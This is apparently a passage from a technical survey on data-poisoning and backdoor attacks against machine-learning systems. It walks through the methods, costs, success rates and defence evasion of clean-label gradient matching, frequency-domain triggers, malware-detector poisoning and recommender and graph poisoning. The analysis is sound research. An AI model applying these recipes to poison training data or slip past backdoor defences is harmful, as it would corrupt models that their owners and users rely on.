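Geiping and colleagues found a way to make poison without any training runs inside the search. Suppose an attacker wants the victim's model to label one particular photograph of an otter "dog". If they could add that photograph to the training set with the label "dog", training would teach the model the wrong answer directly. In clean-label poisoning they can't, but they can slightly alter real photographs of dogs so that training on them moves the weights in nearly the same direction:

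1. Take a model that someone has already trained on clean data, and keep its weights fixed.
2. Compute the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the loss on the otter with the label "dog".
3. Compute the corresponding gradient for the altered dog photographs with their correct labels.
4. Adjust the pixels of the dog photographs, within the budget, to increase the cosine between the two gradients.

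If the cosine is high, a small training step that lowers the loss on the dog photographs also lowers the loss on the otter with its wrong label. The researchers repeated steps 3 and 4 up to 250 times from each of eight random starting points and kept the best result. They also cropped and flipped the photographs at random during the search, so the poison would still work if the victim did the same.

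They produced a poisoned version of ImageNet in less than four hours on a graphics processor (GPU). They estimate that MetaPoison, an earlier attack that differentiates through a few training steps on each of 24 models, would have needed more than 500 GPU days. MetaPoison requires computation equivalent to about 8,900 passes through the training set.

The method that required less computation was also more effective. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded in 90% of trials on a ResNet-18 by altering 1% of the images by up to 16 brightness levels out of 255, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison. On ImageNet, it succeeded 80% of the time by altering 0.05% of the images by up to 8 levels.

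The attacker needs to know roughly what kind of network the victim will train. In a benchmark with a budget of 8 levels on CIFAR-10, poison made with a ResNet-18 succeeded in 45% of trials on that architecture but only 8% on VGG11. Making the poison with models of three architectures raised the success rate on VGG11 to 35%. The search also matches the two gradients only at fixed weights, while the victim's weights change throughout training. The researchers' proof assumes that the match continues to hold, which they support with experiments.

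A gradient-free attacker can't easily use this shortcut, because it requires maximising the cosine similarity between gradients. An attacker who sees only losses or labels must first estimate a gradient over all the network's weights to compute that similarity.

### Turning a harmful gradient into images

Some training systems combine gradients from many participants. A malicious participant can send any list of numbers as a gradient, but an attacker who can only contribute images is limited to gradients that some image produces. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) tests whether an attacker who contributes images can do as much damage as one who sends gradients directly.

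At each training step, the attacker uses the current weights and some similar data to compute a harmful gradient. The attacker then optimises a set of images until their gradient is as close as possible to the harmful one, and adds them to the training batch. The most effective version imitates an existing attack called Little is Enough, which takes the average honest gradient and shifts each entry by a multiple of its standard deviation.

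Poisoning only 1% of the images in each batch made three out of four training runs of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 diverge when the victim averaged the gradients and used stochastic gradient descent, the basic training method. With the Adam optimiser, the same attack only lowered the best validation accuracy from 67.1% to 66.3%, although the network took six passes through the data to reach it instead of four. Sending the harmful gradients directly was more effective than poisoning images, and cut accuracy to about 10%, the level of random guessing, with both optimisers.

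The 1% here is not equivalent to the 1% in *Witches' Brew* (Geiping et al.). Bouaziz et al. assume an attacker who sees the weights throughout training and makes new poison at every step, while the attacker in *Witches' Brew* prepares one dataset in advance and never sees the victim's weights.

### ZO-Min-Max

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients*, developed a poisoning method that uses only loss values. Their method, ZO-Min-Max, avoids retraining a model for every candidate by updating the poison and a model's weights in turn, with one small step for each. Liu and colleagues simplify the problem by having the attacker maximise the same training loss that the victim minimises:

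maximise over p the minimum over θ of g(p, θ)

Here g is the training loss plus λ‖θ‖², a penalty that keeps the weights small. The attacker looks for data on which even the best weights have a high loss. This suits an attacker who wants to make the model worse overall. An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor or get one photograph misclassified needs an objective other than the training loss, so the problem no longer has this form.

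Each round consists of two updates:

pₜ = Π( pₜ₋₁ + α · ĝₚ(pₜ₋₁, θₜ₋₁) )

θₜ = Π( θₜ₋₁ − β · ĝ_θ(pₜ, θₜ₋₁) )

The terms ĝₚ and ĝ_θ are estimates of the gradients of g from random directions, as in score-based evasion attacks. The step sizes are α and β, and Π is a projection, as in PGD. The first update raises the loss by changing the poison, and the second lowers it by changing the weights.

In the example with one weight, let g be the average squared error on the values 1, 2, 3 and p, without a penalty. The search starts with p = 4 and θ = 2, and uses exact gradients with α = 1 and β = 0.25.

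| Round | Poison p | Weight θ | Weight after full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 2.38 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 6.31 | 2.73 | 3.08 |
| 3 | 8.11 | 3.13 | 3.53 |
| 4 | 10.00 | 3.56 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 10.00 | 3.78 | 4.00 |

The weight lags behind the value that full retraining would give, but it is close enough to guide the poison to its limit in the fourth round, after which the weight catches up.

### What the convergence rate guarantees

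Liu and colleagues prove a bound on how far the search is from a stationary point, where no small change to the poison raises the loss and no small change to the weights lowers it. They measure this by a squared gradient, adjusted for the limits on p and θ. Its expected value, averaged over T rounds, is of the order

O(1/T + 1/b + d/q)

where b is the number of training samples used for each estimate, q is the number of random directions and d is the number of variables. Only the first term shrinks as the search gets longer. The other two come from noise in the estimates, and to reduce them the attacker has to use more samples or more directions in every round.

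In the poisoning experiment, T was 50,000, b was 100, q was 5 and d was 100, so the three terms are 0.00002, 0.01 and 20. The bound leaves out constant factors, so these aren't predicted errors, but the term for the number of directions clearly dominates. In practice, a moderate number of directions, above about five, came close to the result with exact gradients. The theory is therefore far too pessimistic for this problem and can't explain why the method worked so well.

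The proof also requires g to be strongly convex in θ. (The paper calls this strong concavity, because it reverses the sign of g.) A strongly convex function curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction, so it has only one minimum. Logistic regression meets the condition because its loss is convex and the penalty adds curvature in every direction.

The training loss of a neural network generally doesn't meet this condition. For example, if two hidden units swap all their weights, the network computes the same function with different values of θ, so a minimum usually has many equivalent copies. The proof therefore doesn't cover deep networks, although the updates could still run on them.

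### The logistic regression test

The researchers tested the poisoning attack on 1,000 artificial samples, using 700 for training and 300 for testing. Each sample had 100 features drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each also had one of two labels, which depended almost entirely on whether its features added up to more than zero.

The attacker could add the same list of 100 numbers to each of 105 training samples, 15% of the total. Sharing one list kept the search to 100 variables instead of 10,500. The changes could be large, since each number could be as high as 2, twice a feature's standard deviation.

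Training on the poisoned data reduced the model's accuracy from 94% to below 70%, averaged over ten trials. The same attack with exact gradients did about as well. Liu and colleagues report that poisoning only 5% of the data also reduced accuracy considerably. A much stronger penalty on the weights (λ = 1 instead of 0.001) made the poisoned model more accurate, but it reduced the accuracy of a model trained without poison to below 90%.

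They also compared ZO-Min-Max with STABLEOPT, a 2018 Bayesian optimisation method for finding solutions that hold up in the worst case. Within 500 seconds, ZO-Min-Max had reduced accuracy much further. However, comparing by computing time favours ZO-Min-Max, because calculating one loss value for logistic regression takes almost no time, while STABLEOPT spends most of its time deciding what to evaluate next. Choosing evaluations this carefully makes more sense when each one is a ten-minute training run, which the experiment doesn't test.

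### Queries that a real victim would not answer

ZO-Min-Max avoids full training runs but needs a very large number of loss values. The pseudocode has two steps per round, one for the poison and one for the weights, and each needs its own gradient estimate. An estimate compares the loss at five nearby points with the loss at the current point, so it takes six loss values for each of the 100 samples in the batch. The total is

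100 samples × 6 points × 2 estimates × 50,000 rounds = 60 million evaluations

This assumes that the attacker computes the loss at the current point once per estimate and reuses it. Recomputing it for every direction would raise the total from 60 million evaluations to 100 million. At 10 milliseconds each, 60 million evaluations would take about a week if run one at a time. That is less than the 35 days for 5,000 training runs, but the attack would still need about 12,000 times as many evaluations as the evasion example, which used 5,000 queries.

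The type of access required is a bigger obstacle than the number of evaluations. To estimate ĝ_θ, the attacker needs the training loss at weights the attacker chooses. A real victim would have to load those weights, compute the loss on the poisoned data and return it, hundreds of thousands of times. An ordinary prediction service accepts only inputs and uses its own weights.

Liu and colleagues describe an attacker who knows neither the training objective nor the clean training data, yet this attacker would still need someone to evaluate that objective on demand. Attackers could instead run the whole search on their own copy of the training program with similar data, but then they could usually compute exact gradients too, unless part of the program has no useful derivative.

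The experiment therefore shows that loss values can replace gradients when the model is small, its training loss is convex and the attacker can evaluate that loss freely. It doesn't show that a gradient-free attacker can poison a neural network. The researchers did attack two neural networks, Inception-v3 and ResNet-50, but only with an evasion attack on trained models. They looked for one perturbation that would work on 40 ImageNet images and both networks, and succeeded about 80% of the time.

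Newer gradient-free methods for bilevel problems have also been tested on evasion attacks. *Stochastic Regret Guarantees for Online Zeroth- and First-Order Bilevel Optimization* (2025) tunes the settings of an evasion attack in its outer problem and searches for the perturbation in its inner one. *ZOBA* (2026) looks for a single perturbation that works on many images and restricts the search to a few variables. In both tests, the classifier's weights stay fixed, so no trial requires retraining.

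## How does black-box search find backdoor triggers and poisoned samples?

A black-box search for a backdoor trigger is feasible if a few numbers describe the trigger and the attacker can test each candidate with a brief retraining instead of a full training run. An attacker who alters 5% of CIFAR-10's training images controls 2,500 images, or about 7.7 million pixel values. But if every altered image carries the same trigger, made of three frequency bands, the attacker chooses only a row, a column and a strength for each band, nine numbers in total.

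An attacker searching for a backdoor trigger also gets a steadier signal than one attacking a single photograph, because they can average the loss over all the images that carry the trigger.

### Images as sums of waves

The discrete cosine transform, which SimBA uses for its low-frequency directions, rewrites an image as a table of wave strengths. Each position in the table is a frequency band. For one colour channel of H by W pixels, the strength of the band in row u and column v is

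D(u, v) = NᵤNᵥ · Σᵢ Σⱼ x(i, j) · cos((2i + 1)uπ / 2H) · cos((2j + 1)vπ / 2W)

where x(i, j) is a pixel value, Nᵤ is √(1/H) if u = 0 and √(2/H) otherwise, and Nᵥ is the same with W. Suppose the grey four-pixel image from earlier forms a square, with 0.2 and 0.5 in the top row and 0.5 and 0.8 in the bottom row. It is then the sum of four patterns, each multiplied by its strength.

| Band | Top row of pattern | Bottom row of pattern | Strength |
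|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), overall brightness | +0.5, +0.5 | +0.5, +0.5 | 1.0 |
| (0, 1), left to right | +0.5, −0.5 | +0.5, −0.5 | −0.3 |
| (1, 0), top to bottom | +0.5, +0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.3 |
| (1, 1), diagonal | +0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, +0.5 | 0 |

In a 2 by 2 image, raising the left-to-right strength by 0.1 brightens both left pixels by 0.05 and darkens both right pixels by 0.05. The L2 change is 0.1 in both the table of strengths and the pixels, so a trigger that is small in one is also small in the other. In a 32 by 32 image, raising one band's strength by 0.5 changes nearly every pixel, but none by more than about 8 brightness levels out of 255.

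The low frequencies are in the top-left corner of the table and represent the image's broad shapes. Blurring and JPEG compression mostly remove high frequencies, so a low-frequency trigger is more likely to survive them.

### LFBA

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm*, used this representation in an attack they call LFBA. They searched only the 18.3% of bands nearest the top-left corner. In a 32 by 32 image, that leaves about 187 bands, which form about 1.1 million sets of three. The attacker minimises

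Σ L(f(x′), t) + ‖x′ − x‖₂

over the choice of bands and strengths. Here x′ is the image x with the trigger added, t is the label the attacker wants, and f is a model trained on the poisoned images. The first term is large when the backdoor works badly, and the second when the trigger changes the image a lot. Each strength also has a limit, ε, which was 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

The attacker doesn't know the victim's network, so f is a partly trained evaluation model of their own. They repeat these steps:

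1. Draw three low-frequency bands and their strengths at random.
2. Add this trigger to the images chosen for poisoning, and label them t.
3. Train the evaluation model on these images for a few epochs (passes through the data), starting from the same weights each time.
4. Calculate the objective, and keep the trigger if it is better than the best one so far.

"Black-box" in the paper's title means that the attacker neither sees nor queries the victim's model. The attacker runs the search on their own model, which they train with ordinary gradients in step 3, and uses a gradient-free method only to choose the trigger.

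### Simulated annealing without the annealing

Qiao and colleagues describe their search as simulated annealing. The usual form of this method changes the current candidate slightly and always accepts an improvement, but it also accepts a candidate that is worse by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T). T is a parameter called the temperature, which falls during the search. For Δ = 0.5, the probability is 61% at a temperature of 1 and 0.7% at a temperature of 0.1. The attacker can therefore escape a poor region early in the search by passing through worse candidates.

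LFBA's published algorithm does neither of these things. It draws every trigger afresh instead of adjusting the previous one, and it never accepts a worse trigger. The temperature isn't part of the acceptance rule and only determines how long the search lasts. For example, if it starts at 1, falls by 10% each round and has to stay at or above 0.1, there are 22 rounds. (The pseudocode replaces the best trigger when the new objective is larger, which would keep the worst trigger. The text describes the opposite, so this looks like a misprint.)

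As published, LFBA is a plain random search. With 200 draws, such a search has an 87% chance of finding at least one of the best 1% of triggers, however many numbers describe a trigger. That only helps if the best 1% are good enough, which depends on how triggers are represented. Any three low-frequency bands make a smooth pattern that a network can learn, whereas random values for 3,072 pixels mostly make fine-grained noise that blurring would weaken.

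### Pareto dominance

LFBA adds the loss to the size of the trigger, which fixes in advance how much visibility the attacker will accept for a stronger backdoor. *LADDER* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) keeps these objectives separate and adds a third, closeness to the zero-frequency band, as a measure of robustness to image processing. The three triggers below are invented, and lower values are better in every column.

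| Trigger | Loss | L2 size | Distance from zero frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.60 | 8 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 6 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.40 | 7 |

One trigger dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates C because it is better in every column, so an attacker has no reason to choose C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A has the lower loss and B is smaller. The Pareto front is the set of triggers that no other trigger dominates, and it contains the best compromises found so far.

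The attacker could use a weighted sum to choose between A and B automatically, but the choice would depend on the weight. If the attacker minimises the loss plus 0.4 times the L2 size, A scores 0.29 and B scores 0.32, so the attacker picks A. If the weight is 0.6, the scores are 0.41 and 0.38, so the attacker picks B.

Liu and colleagues argue that it is hard to find good weights for balancing attack success against trigger size. They optimised a pixel trigger for CIFAR-10 by gradient descent, using different weights. When the weight on success rose from 0.4 to 0.5, the results changed abruptly from small triggers that often failed to large ones that worked. At 0.45, results varied widely between runs.

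Unlike LADDER, this test uses pixels instead of frequencies and finishes optimising the trigger before training the model on it. It therefore supports keeping the objectives separate, but doesn't show that evolutionary search finds better triggers than gradients would in the same space.

### LADDER's search

LADDER's first objective is the loss of a surrogate model after training on the poisoned data, and the second is the L2 norm of the trigger's strengths. The third is the L2 norm of two totals, the sum of the bands' row numbers and the sum of their column numbers. For bands (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, 2), the totals are 6 and 5, so the third objective is √(6² + 5²), or about 7.8.

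The search is an evolutionary loop with a population of ten triggers, run for 20 generations. In each generation, the attacker makes ten new triggers by swapping bands or strengths between existing ones, changing a strength, or moving a band. To score a trigger, the attacker adds it to a subset of the training data, fine-tunes a pretrained surrogate for 20 epochs, measures the loss and restores the original weights. The search takes 210 of these retrainings, ten for the first population and 200 for the later ones.

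The attacker then has 20 triggers and keeps ten. They first keep the triggers that no other trigger dominates, then those that become non-dominated once the first group is set aside, and so on. When the next group is too large for the remaining places, they choose the triggers closest to a preferred combination of values, which for 32 by 32 images was 0.9 for attack success, 0.4 for L2 size and 8 for frequency distance. The standard method would instead choose triggers whose values are far apart, which can fill the population with invisible triggers that fail and reliable triggers that are easy to notice.

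At the end, the attacker picks the trigger whose values are closest to the best value reached on each objective. In the example, these best values form the point (0.05, 0.30, 6). Trigger B is 0.15 from this point and A is about 2.02 away, so the attacker picks B. Nearly all of A's distance comes from the frequency objective, whose values are much larger, so the choice depends on the units unless the attacker rescales the objectives.

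Liu and colleagues report that LADDER's search took 421 seconds for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 2,080 seconds on CelebA, a set of face photographs. If these runs used the default settings, each CIFAR-10 candidate took about two seconds. LADDER therefore avoids most of the retraining time by testing few candidates and training only briefly on each.

As with LFBA, "black-box" refers to the victim. The attacker trains their own surrogate and sends no queries to the victim's model.

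### Success on the victim's model

Both papers poisoned 5% of the training data and then trained the victim model for 200 epochs. The victim models were small convolutional networks for the digit datasets MNIST and SVHN, and versions of ResNet-18 for the other datasets. GTSRB contains German traffic signs, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs. The table gives the attack success rate and the clean accuracy, which is accuracy on images without the trigger.

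| Data | Accuracy without poison | LFBA: clean accuracy | LFBA: success | LADDER: clean accuracy | LADDER: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.41% | 99.39% | 99.72% | | |
| SVHN | 92.81% | | | 92.19% | 99.77% |
| GTSRB | 98.55% | 98.42% | 99.97% | 98.37% | 99.93% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.14% | 92.91% | 99.88% | 92.82% | 99.99% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 54.60% | 53.64% | 99.90% | 54.20% | 99.54% |
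| CelebA | 79.20% | 78.79% | 99.91% | 79.57% | 99.90% |

LADDER's more elaborate search therefore made almost no difference to the success rate. Its triggers were somewhat smaller. Based on the image-quality scores, they typically changed each pixel value by about 1.5 brightness levels on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on CelebA, compared with about 1.6 and 1.2 for LFBA. These comparisons are across two papers because Liu and colleagues did not test LFBA.

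The model used for evaluation can have a different architecture from the victim's. LADDER's main tests used VGG networks as surrogates and other architectures as victims. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues tried all 16 surrogate-victim pairings of four architectures, including a vision transformer. Success rates ranged from 99.07% to 99.97%, and using the same architecture for both gave no consistent advantage. The poison in *Witches' Brew*, by contrast, worked much less well on an architecture it wasn't made for. This may be because any network can learn a visible regularity shared by thousands of relabelled images, whereas clean-label gradient matching depends on the details of one network's weights.

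Success falls when the attacker poisons fewer images. With LFBA, poisoning 0.5% of CIFAR-10 gave a success rate above 86%, but poisoning 0.1%, or 50 images, gave only about 20%. On GTSRB, poisoning 0.1% still gave about 80%. Success also depends on the strength limit, ε. On GTSRB with ε = 0.1, success rose from 77% with one band to 92.8% with four, while ε = 0.01 reduced it to less than 20%. With ε = 1, a single band gave nearly 100%, but such a strong band is easier to notice in the image's spectrum.

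### What each objective contributes

Liu and colleagues also ran LADDER on CIFAR-10 with some of its objectives removed. The last column gives the average success rate after image processing such as blurring or compression.

| Objectives used | Success | L2 size | Success after processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss only | 99.88% | 2.94 | 11.42% |
| Loss and size | 99.99% | 0.40 | 24.94% |
| Loss and frequency | 99.85% | 3.51 | 93.84% |
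| Size and frequency | 94.83% | 0.20 | 64.62% |
| All three | 99.99% | 0.32 | 82.52% |

The search in the fourth row involved no retraining and took about ten seconds, because the attacker can calculate size and frequency without any model. Its trigger still succeeded on 94.83% of images, and in another of the paper's tests, unoptimised low-frequency noise with an L2 size of 0.5 succeeded on 95.89%. Retraining helped find a trigger that was more reliable and survived processing better, but most of the attack's success didn't depend on it.

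The choice of frequencies affected robustness to image processing much more than success on unprocessed images. On CIFAR-10, LFBA's success rate averaged 94.06% after eight kinds of filtering or compression. The same search over all frequencies found a trigger that succeeded on 99.73% of unprocessed images but only 9.04% of processed ones. LADDER averaged 90.23% after processing with low frequencies and 6.94% with the full range. The paper reports 17.27% for the full range because its average includes the result on unprocessed images. In the ablation, LADDER with all three objectives scored 82.52%, so differences of a few points between these tests mean little.

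Low-frequency triggers can be less effective than a simple patch after some kinds of image processing. After JPEG compression at 50% quality, LFBA succeeded on 75.93% of images and LADDER on 79.79%, compared with 92.59% for the BadNets patch.

### Defences against LFBA and LADDER

In the two papers' tests, LFBA and LADDER evaded three well-known defences. STRIP blends a suspect image with clean ones and flags it if the label remains unusually stable. Neural Cleanse looks for a class that the model will assign to almost anything after a very small change. Fine-pruning removes neurons that clean images rarely activate. With LADDER, pruning destroyed the model's accuracy on clean images before it removed the backdoor. In the LFBA test, filtering the images with a mild blur reduced that accuracy from 92.91% to 72.23%, and the trigger still worked on 98.52% of images.

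LADDER did much worse against defences that can inspect the model or change how it trains, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They tested six such defences on CIFAR-10. Without these defences, LADDER's success rate was between 97.5% and 100%.

| Defence | LADDER's success with the defence |
|---|---|
| DBD | 0.0% |
| MOTH | 0.8% |
| CBD | 5.2% |
| FIP | 10.4% |
| ASD | 25.0% |
| MM-BD | 94.9% |

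ASD separates the training data into a clean pool and a suspicious pool during training. LADDER's 25.0% was the highest of the seven attacks tested against ASD. Liu and colleagues attribute this to LADDER's small trigger. They describe both MM-BD and MOTH as effective, but in their own results MM-BD barely affected LADDER.

The victim always has the access that these defences, which the paper calls "white-box", need, because the attack assumes that the victim downloads the poisoned data and trains their own model. If a victim doesn't use them, the reason is more likely to be the extra work, or not knowing that the data is suspect.

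Liu and colleagues also propose a defence that measures how quickly wave strengths fall as frequency rises. The average slope was −1.89 for clean images and −1.82 for LADDER's poisoned images, with a standard deviation of about 0.38 in each group. The distributions overlap almost completely, so the slope can't identify an individual poisoned image, although it might reveal a large collection of them.

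### Clean-label poison for malware detectors

LFBA and LADDER relabel their poisoned images, which an attacker can't do if somebody else assigns the labels. In *RAMP*, Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider a malware detector whose owner regularly fine-tunes it on newly submitted programs. The attacker submits harmless programs that carry a trigger, and these are correctly labelled "benign". The attacker wants the updated detector to accept malware with the same trigger.

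Poisoning with harmless programs is difficult because the detector already classifies them as benign, so training on them does little to make it learn the trigger. With cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to the "malware" logit for a benign program equals the model's current probability that the program is malware. A program with a probability of 0.85 therefore pushes the model towards "benign" more than 40 times as strongly as one with a probability of 0.02, which barely changes the model.

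RAMP therefore uses an evasion attack in reverse. It changes harmless programs so that the current detector scores them as malware, although they remain harmless:

maximise L(f(x + δ), benign) over δ

Here f is the detector before its update and δ is a change that leaves the program's behaviour intact. The attacker then adds the trigger in a separate part of the program. The update trains the detector on samples that look malicious but are labelled benign, and the trigger they share is an easy way to fit those labels.

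RAMP's genetic algorithm starts from 20 random changes to a program and runs for 50 generations, which takes 1,000 queries per program. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attacker needs 320 programs, which take at least 320,000 queries. The real number is higher because Xin and colleagues prepared more programs than they used and chose those with the highest malware scores.

Each change can involve up to 20,000 bytes, so this search succeeds without a short description of the poison. This is practical because each trial requires only one query to an existing detector instead of retraining. The search uses the malware score as a proxy for the real objective, the success of the backdoor after the update, which it never measures.

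Both the victim and the search are black-box here. The attacker doesn't know the detector's architecture or weights, and the genetic algorithm works directly from the detector's scores. The attack needs stronger access than LFBA or LADDER does, because the detector's owner has to return scores and answer hundreds of thousands of queries.

Starting from random bytes was important. Evasion attacks can save queries by starting from content in the target class, which here would be pieces of malware. Xin and colleagues compared the two starting points by submitting 100 poisoned programs of each kind to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus engines. At least five engines flagged 97% of the programs that started from malware content, but only 1% of those that started from random bytes. Programs in the first group would therefore usually lose their benign labels. They also share malicious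 patterns, which the detector can learn instead of the trigger, and they failed as poison at every rate tested. Adding random bytes without optimising them gave no clear benefit over using the trigger alone.

Xin and colleagues tested RAMP on MalConv and MalConvGCG, two networks that read a program's raw bytes. They used 40,000 Windows programs, half of them malware. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the success rate over five random seeds for one of the two versions of the attack.

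| Detector | Poisoning rate | Trigger only | RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 1% | 5% ± 1 | 73% ± 19 |
| MalConv | 10% | 31% ± 11 | 73% ± 20 |
| MalConvGCG | 1% | 10% ± 11 | 14% ± 9 |
| MalConvGCG | 10% | 27% ± 20 | 46% ± 19 |

The gain on MalConv is large, but the paper's summary claim of over 90% success at a 1% poisoning rate fits its best runs better than its average. On MalConvGCG at 1%, the difference is well within the variation between seeds. Clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.34 percentage points.

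RAMP also strengthened two existing attacks that use more elaborate triggers. At a poisoning rate of 1% on MalConv, it raised the success rate of one of them, MalPDT, from 2.93% to 94.20%. On MalConvGCG, one version of RAMP left MalPDT at 1.83%, while the other raised it to 81.98%. Xin and colleagues give no standard deviations for these tests, and such differences could be partly due to chance, given the spread in the main results.

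Three defences did little against RAMP. Fine-pruning lowered the attack's success rate on MalConv from 95.43% to 88.60%. STRIP missed every poisoned program, even when set to reject 5% of clean ones. Anti-Backdoor Learning looks for training samples that the model learns unusually quickly, but RAMP makes its samples hard to learn. The defence found none of the 320 poisoned programs on MalConv and reduced clean accuracy to 56%, close to guessing.

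### Triggers for network traffic and trained agents

Dong and colleagues also describe GABAttack, which targets network-traffic classifiers trained by federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. A genetic algorithm chooses the values and locations of a trigger that differs from input to input. Participants in federated learning normally receive the shared model, so an attacker among them could often compute its gradients, and "black-box" would then describe only the search, not the attacker's access to the model.

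An attacker with that access might do better to use gradients. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did so in *TooBadRL* for agents that learn by trial and error to perform tasks such as balancing a pole. The agent's input is a list of measurements, and the trigger sets one or more of them to a fixed value. Earlier attacks usually picked this value by a simple rule, such as the midpoint or an end of the allowed range.

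TooBadRL waits until the agent's performance stops improving, then ranks the measurements by how much they influence its actions. This ranking needs only the agent's outputs. To set the value, the attacker starts from the midpoint and follows the gradient of

−log π(a | s)

where s is a typical input with the trigger in place and π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes the attacker's chosen action, a. The attacker also interferes with training by sometimes forcing that action and by rewarding it when the trigger is present.

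Li and colleagues report that replacing the optimised settings with simple heuristics greatly reduced success rates. They also compared the full method with five earlier attacks on nine tasks. With PPO, a common training algorithm, TooBadRL succeeded 94.78% of the time (99.94% according to the paper's introduction) on Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. TrojDRL, which uses fixed values, succeeded 51.39% of the time, and BadRL 93.40%. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, TrojDRL slightly outperformed TooBadRL, with 98.72% against 98.26%, but reduced the agent's normal performance score to 0.61, compared with 0.94.

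These comparisons don't isolate the gradient's contribution, because TooBadRL also chooses when to start the attack and which measurement to change. When the trigger is a single number in a known range, the attacker could test 100 evenly spaced values with 100 forward passes. Beating the midpoint shows that the choice of value matters, but not that a gradient is needed to find a good one.

TooBadRL searches for the trigger value by backpropagating through the agent's network, which requires the network's weights at that stage of training, so neither the search nor the victim is black-box. Under the paper's threat model, however, the attacker does not know the network's structure or final weights. The two could be consistent if the attacker trained a similar agent in the same environment and optimised the trigger on that copy.

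## When is it worth searching for poisoned data?

An attacker has reason to search for poisoned data if they can measure how well each candidate works and if poison chosen by a simple rule isn't good enough. In the LADDER tests, unoptimised frequency noise already succeeded on about 95% of images, so even a perfect search could add only about five percentage points. Both conditions held for RAMP's attack on the MalConv malware detector, because each query returned a score and the trigger alone seldom worked at a low poisoning rate.

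### Recommender systems as a source of feedback

Recommender systems, which suggest products to buy or videos to watch, give attackers unusually direct feedback. They learn from what users click on, so anyone with an account can add training data. Many retrain often to keep up with new items and changing tastes, and then show users the new rankings. An attacker who wants to promote a product can have fake accounts click on various items, wait for the company to retrain the system at its own expense, and check whether the product appears more often.

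Instead, the attack takes time. If the system updates once a day, the 5,000 trials in the earlier example would take almost 14 years, so the attacker needs a method that works with far fewer trials.

There are simple rules for poisoning recommenders. *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (Yang, Gong and Cai, 2017) proposes injecting fake co-visitations, which make it look as if the same people visit two items. Another common rule is to click on the target item and a few popular ones, so that the system associates them. According to *DRLAttack* (2025), such rules often fail against complex recommenders, which gives attackers a reason to search for poisoned data instead.

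### PoisonRec

Song, Li and colleagues (2020), in *PoisonRec*, treat the attack as reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which choices work. The problem has three parts:

- The state is the list of items that a fake account has clicked on so far.
- The action is the next item to click on.
- The reward is how often the target item appears in recommendations after the system has trained on the clicks.

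The reward arrives only after the whole sequence, so one trial doesn't show which click helped. The agent has to try many sequences and make the successful kinds more likely. It needs no knowledge of the recommender's algorithm or weights.

With 4,000 items and 20 clicks, there are about 10⁷² possible sequences. Song and colleagues therefore arrange the choice of item as a binary tree. If the items are at the ends of the branches, the agent can pick one of 4,000 with 12 left-or-right decisions. What the agent learns about a branch applies to every item on it, so the agent doesn't have to learn about each item separately.

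The researchers tested PoisonRec on eight widely used recommendation algorithms and four real-world datasets, and report good results. The data came from real users, but the researchers ran the victim models themselves and could retrain them whenever they wanted. An attacker on a live service has to wait for each update. Real users' behaviour changes during that wait, so the target item may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the fake clicks.

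### Spy accounts

*DRLAttack* notes that most services now show a recommendation list only to the user it is for. Its black-box version therefore adds spy accounts, which imitate real users and let the attacker see the lists those accounts receive. The idea is older. *Towards Robust Recommendation*, a 2024 review, describes spy users in connection with CopyAttack, a reinforcement learning attack from 2021.

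DRLAttack also narrows the choice of items. For data that records only clicks, it measures the similarity of two items by the Jaccard coefficient:

J(a, b) = users who clicked on both / users who clicked on at least one

If 30 users clicked on both a kettle and a teapot and 120 clicked on at least one of them, the similarity is 0.25. The agent chooses from a mix of the items most similar to the target and ordinary items, which make the fake accounts look less suspicious. The reward is a weighted sum of how often the target appears in the spy accounts' lists and how high it ranks there.

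The reward is noisy when the attacker has few spy accounts. Suppose the attacker has 50 and the system recommends the target item to 1% of users. If the spies are typical users, there is a 61% chance that none of them sees it. If a new set of clicks doubles the item's reach to 2%, there is still a 36% chance that none of them sees it. In those cases the attacker can't use the item's ranking either, because the item isn't on any of the spies' lists.

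DRLAttack, this method's 2025 successor, also learned on simulated victims, because the researchers built it with RecBole, a software library of recommender algorithms. *Towards Robust Recommendation* lists low data efficiency and unstable learning among the remaining problems with reinforcement learning attacks. On a live service, low data efficiency would mean the attacker has to wait for more updates. *CheatAgent* (2025), which attacks recommenders built on language models, adds that ordinary reinforcement learning agents struggle with text, such as item titles.

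### NIPA

*Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) applies a similar method to graphs. Its attack, NIPA, adds fake nodes to the graph on which a victim trains a classifier. On a social network, the attacker might create fake profiles and persuade real members to connect with them. The attacker aims to lower the classifier's overall accuracy without changing any links between real nodes.

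In NIPA, the state is the current poisoned graph with the labels of its fake nodes. In each action, the agent picks a fake node, links it to another node and chooses the fake node's label. With 28 fake nodes, 2,810 real nodes and seven labels, there are about 556,000 possible actions. The agent makes the three choices one after another, using a separate network to score the options for each, so it considers fewer than 2,900 options per action.

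The reward is +1 if the action lowers the accuracy of a classifier trained on the poisoned graph, and −1 otherwise. Giving a reward only at the end would make it hard to determine which links had helped. In this example the budget allows about 160 new links, so one pass requires training about 160 classifiers. That is practical for a small graph network, but not for a large model.

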